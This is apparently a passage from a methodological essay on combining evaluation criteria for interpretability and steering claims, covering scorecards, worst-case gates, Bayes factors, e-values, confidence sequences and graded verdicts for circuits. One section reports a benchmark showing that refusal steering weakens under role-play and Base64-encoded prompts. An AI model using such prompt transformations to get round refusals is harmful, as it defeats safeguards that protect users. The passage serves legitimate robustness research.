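Allowing one miss does less harm when two criteria can rule out the same rival. The researchers could replace one of the ordinary criteria with a test on formal texts that have short sentences. If the sentence-length rival also had only a 5% chance of passing that test, it would meet all six criteria 0.2% of the time and at least five about 6% of the time. The true claim's pass rates would stay at 53% and 89%.

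Allowing one failure also does less harm when the results are repetitions of one test. Liu and Chen's rule let one of three networks fail, but it applied the same criteria and controls to every network. A rival explanation that failed in one network would probably have failed in the others, so excusing one failure would have done little to help it pass.

### Twenty-three out of 29

A scorecard reports how many criteria the results met, without giving an overall verdict. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of sign errors in mathematics, provides a large example. It looked for the layers where a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation, then tried to correct the sign by subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations at those layers.

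They registered six predictions for each of five models:

1. The model settles on the wrong sign in its late layers.
2. Certain named layers push towards the sign it writes.
3. One direction separates the cases with a written minus from those with a written plus.
4. Removing that direction, or the layers' contribution, weakens the wrong sign.
5. Related interventions change correct answers in a stated way.
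6. Steering flips wrong signs, while a control direction of equal size does nothing.

For Phi, the researchers expected the opposite on predictions 4 to 6, that the interventions would have little or no effect. Before measuring anything on Gemma, they withdrew the pass mark for its fifth prediction, which left 29 checks.

| Model | Met | Near-miss | Missed | Predictions that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
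| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The results met 23 of the 29 checks, or 79%. A single pass-or-fail gate over all 29 would have returned 0, which describes the result poorly. But the total doesn't show that one model, Gemma, accounts for four of the six shortfalls. Without Gemma, the score is 22 out of 24.

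The total also combines checks with opposite meanings. Phi's perfect score means that steering failed there, as predicted, so a reader can't tell from "23 out of 29" how often steering worked. The pass marks also overlap, since steering had to flip at least 5% of the signs in Gemma and at most 10% in Phi. A rate of 7% in both models would have confirmed that steering works in Gemma and that it doesn't in Phi. The actual rates, 27.3% in Gemma and 4.1% in Phi, were far enough apart to avoid this problem.

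The difficulty of a check also varied between models. For Gemma, a "late" decision had to fall in roughly the last tenth of the network, while for the other four models it could fall in the last quarter. Gemma needed 50% of its errors to qualify on each of two tasks, but reached 42.9% on determinants and 39.7% on integration by parts. The main text's figure of 72% for Gemma on determinants uses the last-quarter definition and counts only cases with a clear decision.

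The labels "met", "near-miss" and "miss" aren't quite comparable across models. Phi and Mistral both met the timing prediction on determinants and narrowly missed it on integration. Phi's result counts as met because its plan used a pooled rule for this prediction, but Mistral's counts as a near-miss. One of Gemma's near-misses was numerically close, since removing the layers' contribution lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.24 and the plan required 1.5. In another, one of the two named layers pushed in the wrong direction. In a third, the minus and plus cases came out in reverse order at two layers and in the predicted order at only one. Qwen's cases came out in reverse order at both of its registered layers, which the researchers scored as a miss.

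The researchers attribute Gemma's results to freezing the wrong layers, but they kept the scores from those layers. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the main text lists the frozen layers as 58 and 60 and the appendix lists them as 55 and 58.

The total also depends on what the researchers include. One of Llama's six checks was exploratory, added after they had frozen the others, and without it the score is 22 out of 28. They also judged Llama on integration by parts, using a separate plan with 12 pass marks. The results met 11 of them, and the researchers called the set confirmed. Adding this set to the full total, including the exploratory check, would give 34 out of 41.

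How much the misses matter depends on the claim. The claim in the paper's title needs only one clear counterexample, a model whose decision is easy to locate and hard to change. Phi is one, because 94.7% of its determinant errors were late and steering flipped only 4.1%. Gemma's misses hardly affect that claim, but they would count heavily against a claim that the same account holds in every model. A scorecard would be easier to read if it listed each check under the claim it tests.

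### Averages and worst cases

Averaging is a compensatory rule, meaning that high margins on some criteria can offset failures on others. The six margins in the formality example were +11, +10, −2, +2, +7 and +3, which average about +5.2, a comfortable pass. If the lead over the sentence-length direction had been zero, its margin would have been −10, but the average would still have passed at +3.8.

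The researchers could give the wrong-concept control more weight. If the other five criteria shared the remaining weight equally, the control would need over 40% of the total to make the average negative at a lead of zero, and over 77% at the actual lead of 8. It would then be almost a veto. Averaging also requires a common scale, and this one treats a point of lost factual accuracy as equal to a point of formality.

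Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, use the worst case instead. They test steering methods at one fixed strength, without readjusting it for each new condition, and judge them at three gates. Gate 1 concerns control of the target behaviour, Gate 2 concerns damage to other abilities, and Gate 3 concerns robustness when someone changes the form of the prompt. For Gate 3, they calculate

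retention = (score on altered prompts) / (score on ordinary prompts)

where the score is the average probability that the steered model gives to the target answer. The alterations include role-play instructions, rewritten templates and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A method passes if its lowest retention is high enough.

Ding and colleagues report eight combinations of model and method for steering a model towards refusing requests. CAA, one of the two methods, adds a difference between average activations, much like *v*, and ITI is a related method. Four of the eight show how the average and the worst case can disagree:

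| Model and method | Ordinary score | Base64 score | Mean retention | Worst retention | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.976 | 0.653 | fail |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.951 | 0.828 | pass |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.949 | 0.640 | fail |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.872 | 0.662 | fail |

All eight model-method pairs had a mean retention of at least 0.872, which makes them look fairly robust. Only Gemma-7B with CAA passed when judged by worst-case retention. Llama-2-13B with CAA had almost the same mean as Gemma-7B with CAA but the lowest worst-case retention of the eight. Llama-2-13B with ITI had the highest mean, partly because role-play prompts raised its score from 0.75 to 0.88, which offset the collapse under Base64.

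Judging by the worst case is sensible for a tool that people will use in unpredictable conditions. But the one pass, Gemma-7B with CAA, is less impressive than it looks. All eight combinations scored between 0.46 and 0.51 under Base64, so dividing by the ordinary score favored Gemma-7B with CAA, whose weak steering had given it the lowest ordinary score. The formula also doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered model on the same encoded prompts. Low retention could therefore mean that the model couldn't read the prompt, which would be a validity problem.

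Gate 1 should detect weak steering, since it requires adequate control, improvement over the unsteered model and stability together. All eight combinations failed it. But Ding and colleagues report the three gates separately instead of multiplying them, so the profile for Gemma-7B with CAA is "Utility + Robust". A reader who doesn't notice that Gate 1 is missing could mistake that for a success.

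Averaging is much safer when all the numbers measure the same thing, such as *v*'s lead in each of ten settings. A rival explanation can't benefit from that average unless it does well in most of the settings.

### Measuring the strength of the evidence

Researchers can also report how strongly the data favour one explanation over another. The earlier discussion of near-misses used likelihood ratios for this, and a likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses is a Bayes factor.

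Suppose that a judge sees two replies to each of 100 prompts, one steered with *v* and one with the sentence-length direction, and picks the more formal. If *v* has no advantage, it should win 50% of the time. Suppose that the researchers' account of formality predicts 60%, and that *v* wins 62. Then

Bayes factor = P(data | 60%) / P(data | 50%) = (0.6/0.5)⁶² × (0.4/0.5)³⁸ = 1.2⁶² × 0.8³⁸ ≈ 17

The data are about 17 times as probable if *v* wins 60% of the time as if it wins half. Someone who started with even odds between these two rates should now give about 17 to 1 in favor of 60%. With one fewer win, 61, the factor would have been about 11, so a single reply changes the strength of the evidence modestly and no threshold reverses the conclusion.

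A Bayes factor depends on what the alternative predicts. If the account of formality had predicted that *v* would win 80% of the time, the same 62 wins would have favoured "no advantage" by about 290 to 1. Researchers can spread the prediction over a range of values, but they still have to choose the range, ideally before seeing the data.

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis without requiring a correct alternative. Researchers calculate it by a rule under which its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a larger chance would push the average above 1. The 17 from the example is also an e-value, and betting explains why. Start with one unit, multiply it by 1.2 whenever *v* wins and by 0.8 whenever it loses. If *v* has no advantage, each bet is fair:

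0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

Turning a stake of one unit into 17 would therefore take considerable luck. If the 60% prediction was wrong, the stake may grow slowly or shrink, but the chance of a false alarm stays within its limit.

At the 5% level, a stake of 17 falls short of the required 20, although an ordinary one-sided test on 62 wins out of 100 gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. The stricter requirement allows researchers to look at the result and then collect more data, which would invalidate the ordinary test. If *v* wins 31 of the next 50 comparisons, the stake grows by another factor of 1.2³¹ × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 4.1, to about 69. That is above 20, so they can stop.

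With either measure, researchers still have to decide how to combine criteria. Suppose that five criteria have e-values of 1,000 and the sixth has 0.5. Like the pooled *z*-scores earlier, the average (about 833) is strong evidence only that at least one of the six effects exists. For the claim that all six exist, the researchers should report the smallest e-value, 0.5, which is still a graded measure of evidence. If one effect is absent, the smallest e-value can't exceed the e-value for that effect, so its expected value is still at most 1. The intersection-union test uses the largest *p*-value for the same reason.

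### Intervals that allow early stopping

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) applies the betting method to interpretability experiments. A typical score in these experiments is the share of a model's normal behaviour that returns when researchers patch activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Asiaee first defines such a score as an average over stated inputs and interventions. The choice of interventions can change the claim considerably. For example, a test that swaps parts of the internal state between two runs is much harsher when each part has a 50% chance of being swapped than when it has a 10% chance. A fidelity of 0.95 at one rate is therefore little evidence of fidelity at the other.

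The method then produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each test. With 95% confidence, all of them contain the true value, however often the researchers look and whenever they stop. To find each interval, Asiaee bets against every possible value *m* of the average. After a test with score *B*, the stake against *m* is multiplied by

1 + λ(*B* − *m*)

where λ is the size of the bet. With *m* = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a win (*B* = 1) gives 1.2 and a loss (*B* = 0) gives 0.8, as in the formality example. The interval contains every *m* against which the stake has stayed below 20. Asiaee's λ adapts to the earlier results, which narrows the intervals when the scores vary little.

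Letting researchers check the results as they go can require many more tests. With a simpler formula that Asiaee also gives, 738 tests produce a 95% interval of ±0.05 if the researchers fix that number in advance. The matching confidence sequence is about ±0.11 after 738 tests and needs about 4,200 to reach ±0.05. The betting version reduced the testing needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments, which used networks that read handwritten digits and a circuit in GPT-2 small.

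Researchers looking for counterexamples may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep this from distorting the reported score, Asiaee reweights the results so that the average still reflects the original mix of interventions, and includes some tests drawn from that mix so that no single result gets an enormous weight.

Asiaee certifies a claim only when the lower end of the interval reaches a stated minimum. This brings back a threshold, but an estimate that lands just above it by luck no longer passes. A certificate also doesn't rule out rival explanations. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, circuits that shared few connections reproduced a model's behaviour about equally well, so several incompatible circuits could each be certified.

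### Grades for circuits

An early attempt to judge circuits by more than one standard came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested two circuits that programmers had built into a model and four that other researchers had discovered. Three of the tests were strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random example, the circuit alone is about as likely to outperform the full model as the full model is to outperform it.
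- *Independence*: after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no unnecessary connections.

Shi and colleagues ran a looser test on the four discovered circuits, checking whether removing each circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They drew the random circuits either from the rest of the model or from the whole model.

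| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits from the rest | Beats random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | yes | yes | yes | not reported | not reported |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
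| Indirect object (choosing between two names) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A rule that requires passing all three strict tests would pass the built-in circuits and fail all four discovered ones without distinguishing among them. The looser tests show that the discovered circuits are much better than arbitrary pieces of the model, but they rank them differently from the strict tests. The docstring circuit passes one strict test and fails a loose one, while the indirect-object circuit fails every strict test and passes both loose ones. Using a single score would require deciding which of these is worse, and the results don't settle that.

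How far a circuit falls short on a single test also matters. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits both failed the minimality test, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's connections without losing fidelity, and only about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's.

A circuit passes the strict tests when they detect no fault. With less data, the tests are more likely to miss a fault, so more circuits pass. An equivalence test of the kind described earlier avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the difference is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their own equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

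Mechanistic Validity, an online framework whose taxonomy was last updated in May 2026, replaces scores with verbal grades. The argument in Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* is that two circuits with the same total can have very different strengths. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* adds that a figure such as 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence has, and sets out five grades:

- *Proposed*: a precise, testable claim with at least one measurement.
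- *Causally suggestive*: disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components.
- *Mechanistically supported*: the mechanism is also enough to produce the behaviour, and disrupting it affects this behaviour much more than others.
- *Triangulated*: methods with different assumptions agree.
- *Validated*: the account is complete within a stated scope.

Two other verdicts fall outside this order. "Underdetermined" means the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means it contradicts the claim.

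This system applies a separate all-or-nothing rule for each grade. A claim must meet every condition for a grade, and its weakest kind of evidence sets the grade, so excellent causal results can't make up for unreliable measurement. Unlike under a single pass-or-fail rule, a claim that misses the next grade keeps the one it already has.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the grades to the original indirect-object circuit, a set of 26 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 small. On its own, the circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name under one ablation method, but less than 50% under others. Its grade is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". It falls short of the higher grade partly because the 87% has no confidence interval, rival circuits exist, and nobody had systematically checked whether removing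 this circuit damages other tasks. A researcher can tell from each of these gaps what experiment to run next, but not from three strict failures.

The grades are less exact than they look, however. "Approaching" describes a position between two grades, which the framework's rules don't allow. The rules also limit a claim with unreliable measurements to "Proposed", and the case study lists reliability as "not reported". The grade, like a gate's verdict, can therefore depend on whether a missing result counts as a failure. The order of the grades isn't settled either, because Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* places "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported". It also states that no published paper has reached the top grade, but the list of verdicts gives a published study of modular addition as an example of that grade.

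### Keeping some conditions mandatory

A rule can be lenient about some criteria and strict about others. In the earlier formality gate example, the two rivals were sentence length and a generic push. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of passing the control designed to exclude it and a 90% chance of passing each of the other criteria.

| Rule | True claim passes | Sentence-length rival passes | Generic-push rival passes |
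|---|---|---|---|
| All six criteria | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| Any five | 89% | 61% | 61% |
| Wrong-concept control and any four others | 83% | 5% | 60% |
| Both controls and any three others | 77% | 4% | 4% |

The last rule keeps about two thirds of the gain from allowing one miss, and it lets through hardly more false claims than the strict gate. In the original experiment *v* would still fail, because it missed a mandatory control. The advantage depends on knowing which rivals exist. If only the held-out criterion can show that *v* works just on business emails, that criterion has to be mandatory too.

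*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* combines graded scores with mandatory conditions on a larger scale. It concerns models that handle new combinations of familiar words, such as "Mary loves John" after "John loves Mary". The researchers ask whether a proposed representation, for example of who did what to whom, exists inside the model and whether the model uses it. They convert each measurement *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

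score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*x* − τ)/*s*))

Here τ is the threshold, *s* sets how quickly the score changes around it, and *d* is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are. A measurement at the threshold scores 0.5. With τ = 0.50, *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 1, a measurement of 0.49 scores 0.45, one of 0.51 scores 0.55, and one of 0.40 scores 0.12.

The researchers take a weighted average of these scores and compare the result with the pattern expected for each possible verdict: that the representation is unsupported, present but not shown to be used, or causally used. Correct answers carry at most 4% of the weight, so they can't establish on their own that the model uses the representation. A verdict of causal use also requires that the interventions leave the activations in a realistic state and that the effects appear on the particular items where the explanation predicts them. The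 verdict is "Undetermined" if too much evidence is missing, the best-scoring verdict is only narrowly ahead, or the requirements conflict.

The researchers tested the protocol on 41 cases in which they knew whether the representation was causally used. It was used in 7 and not in the other 34. Treating any readable information as used gave 13 false verdicts of causal use. Relying on interventions without the mandatory conditions gave 7 false verdicts, and the full protocol gave 1. The protocol recognized all 7 cases of causal use, so its 6 abstentions were all among the other 34. With only 7 cases of causal use to test on, though, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 35%.

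As with any gate, the researchers had to choose the weights and thresholds, but they checked how much the choice mattered. Their two main verdicts were that T5, a small language model, causally uses a representation of which word fills which role, and that a competing geometric explanation is unsupported. Both verdicts held under all 487 parameter settings they tried that were compatible with the calibration cases, and with five training seeds. They rejected the geometric explanation as a family only after every candidate on a list fixed in advance had failed.

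Some sharp cutoffs remain. The best-scoring verdict has to lead the next by more than 0.10, so a lead of 0.11 can produce a decision where a lead of 0.09 produces none. But falling below that cutoff changes a decision to an abstention. A small change in the scores could reverse a verdict only by moving the result across the whole undetermined zone, so measurements of 0.49 and 0.51 no longer lead to opposite conclusions.
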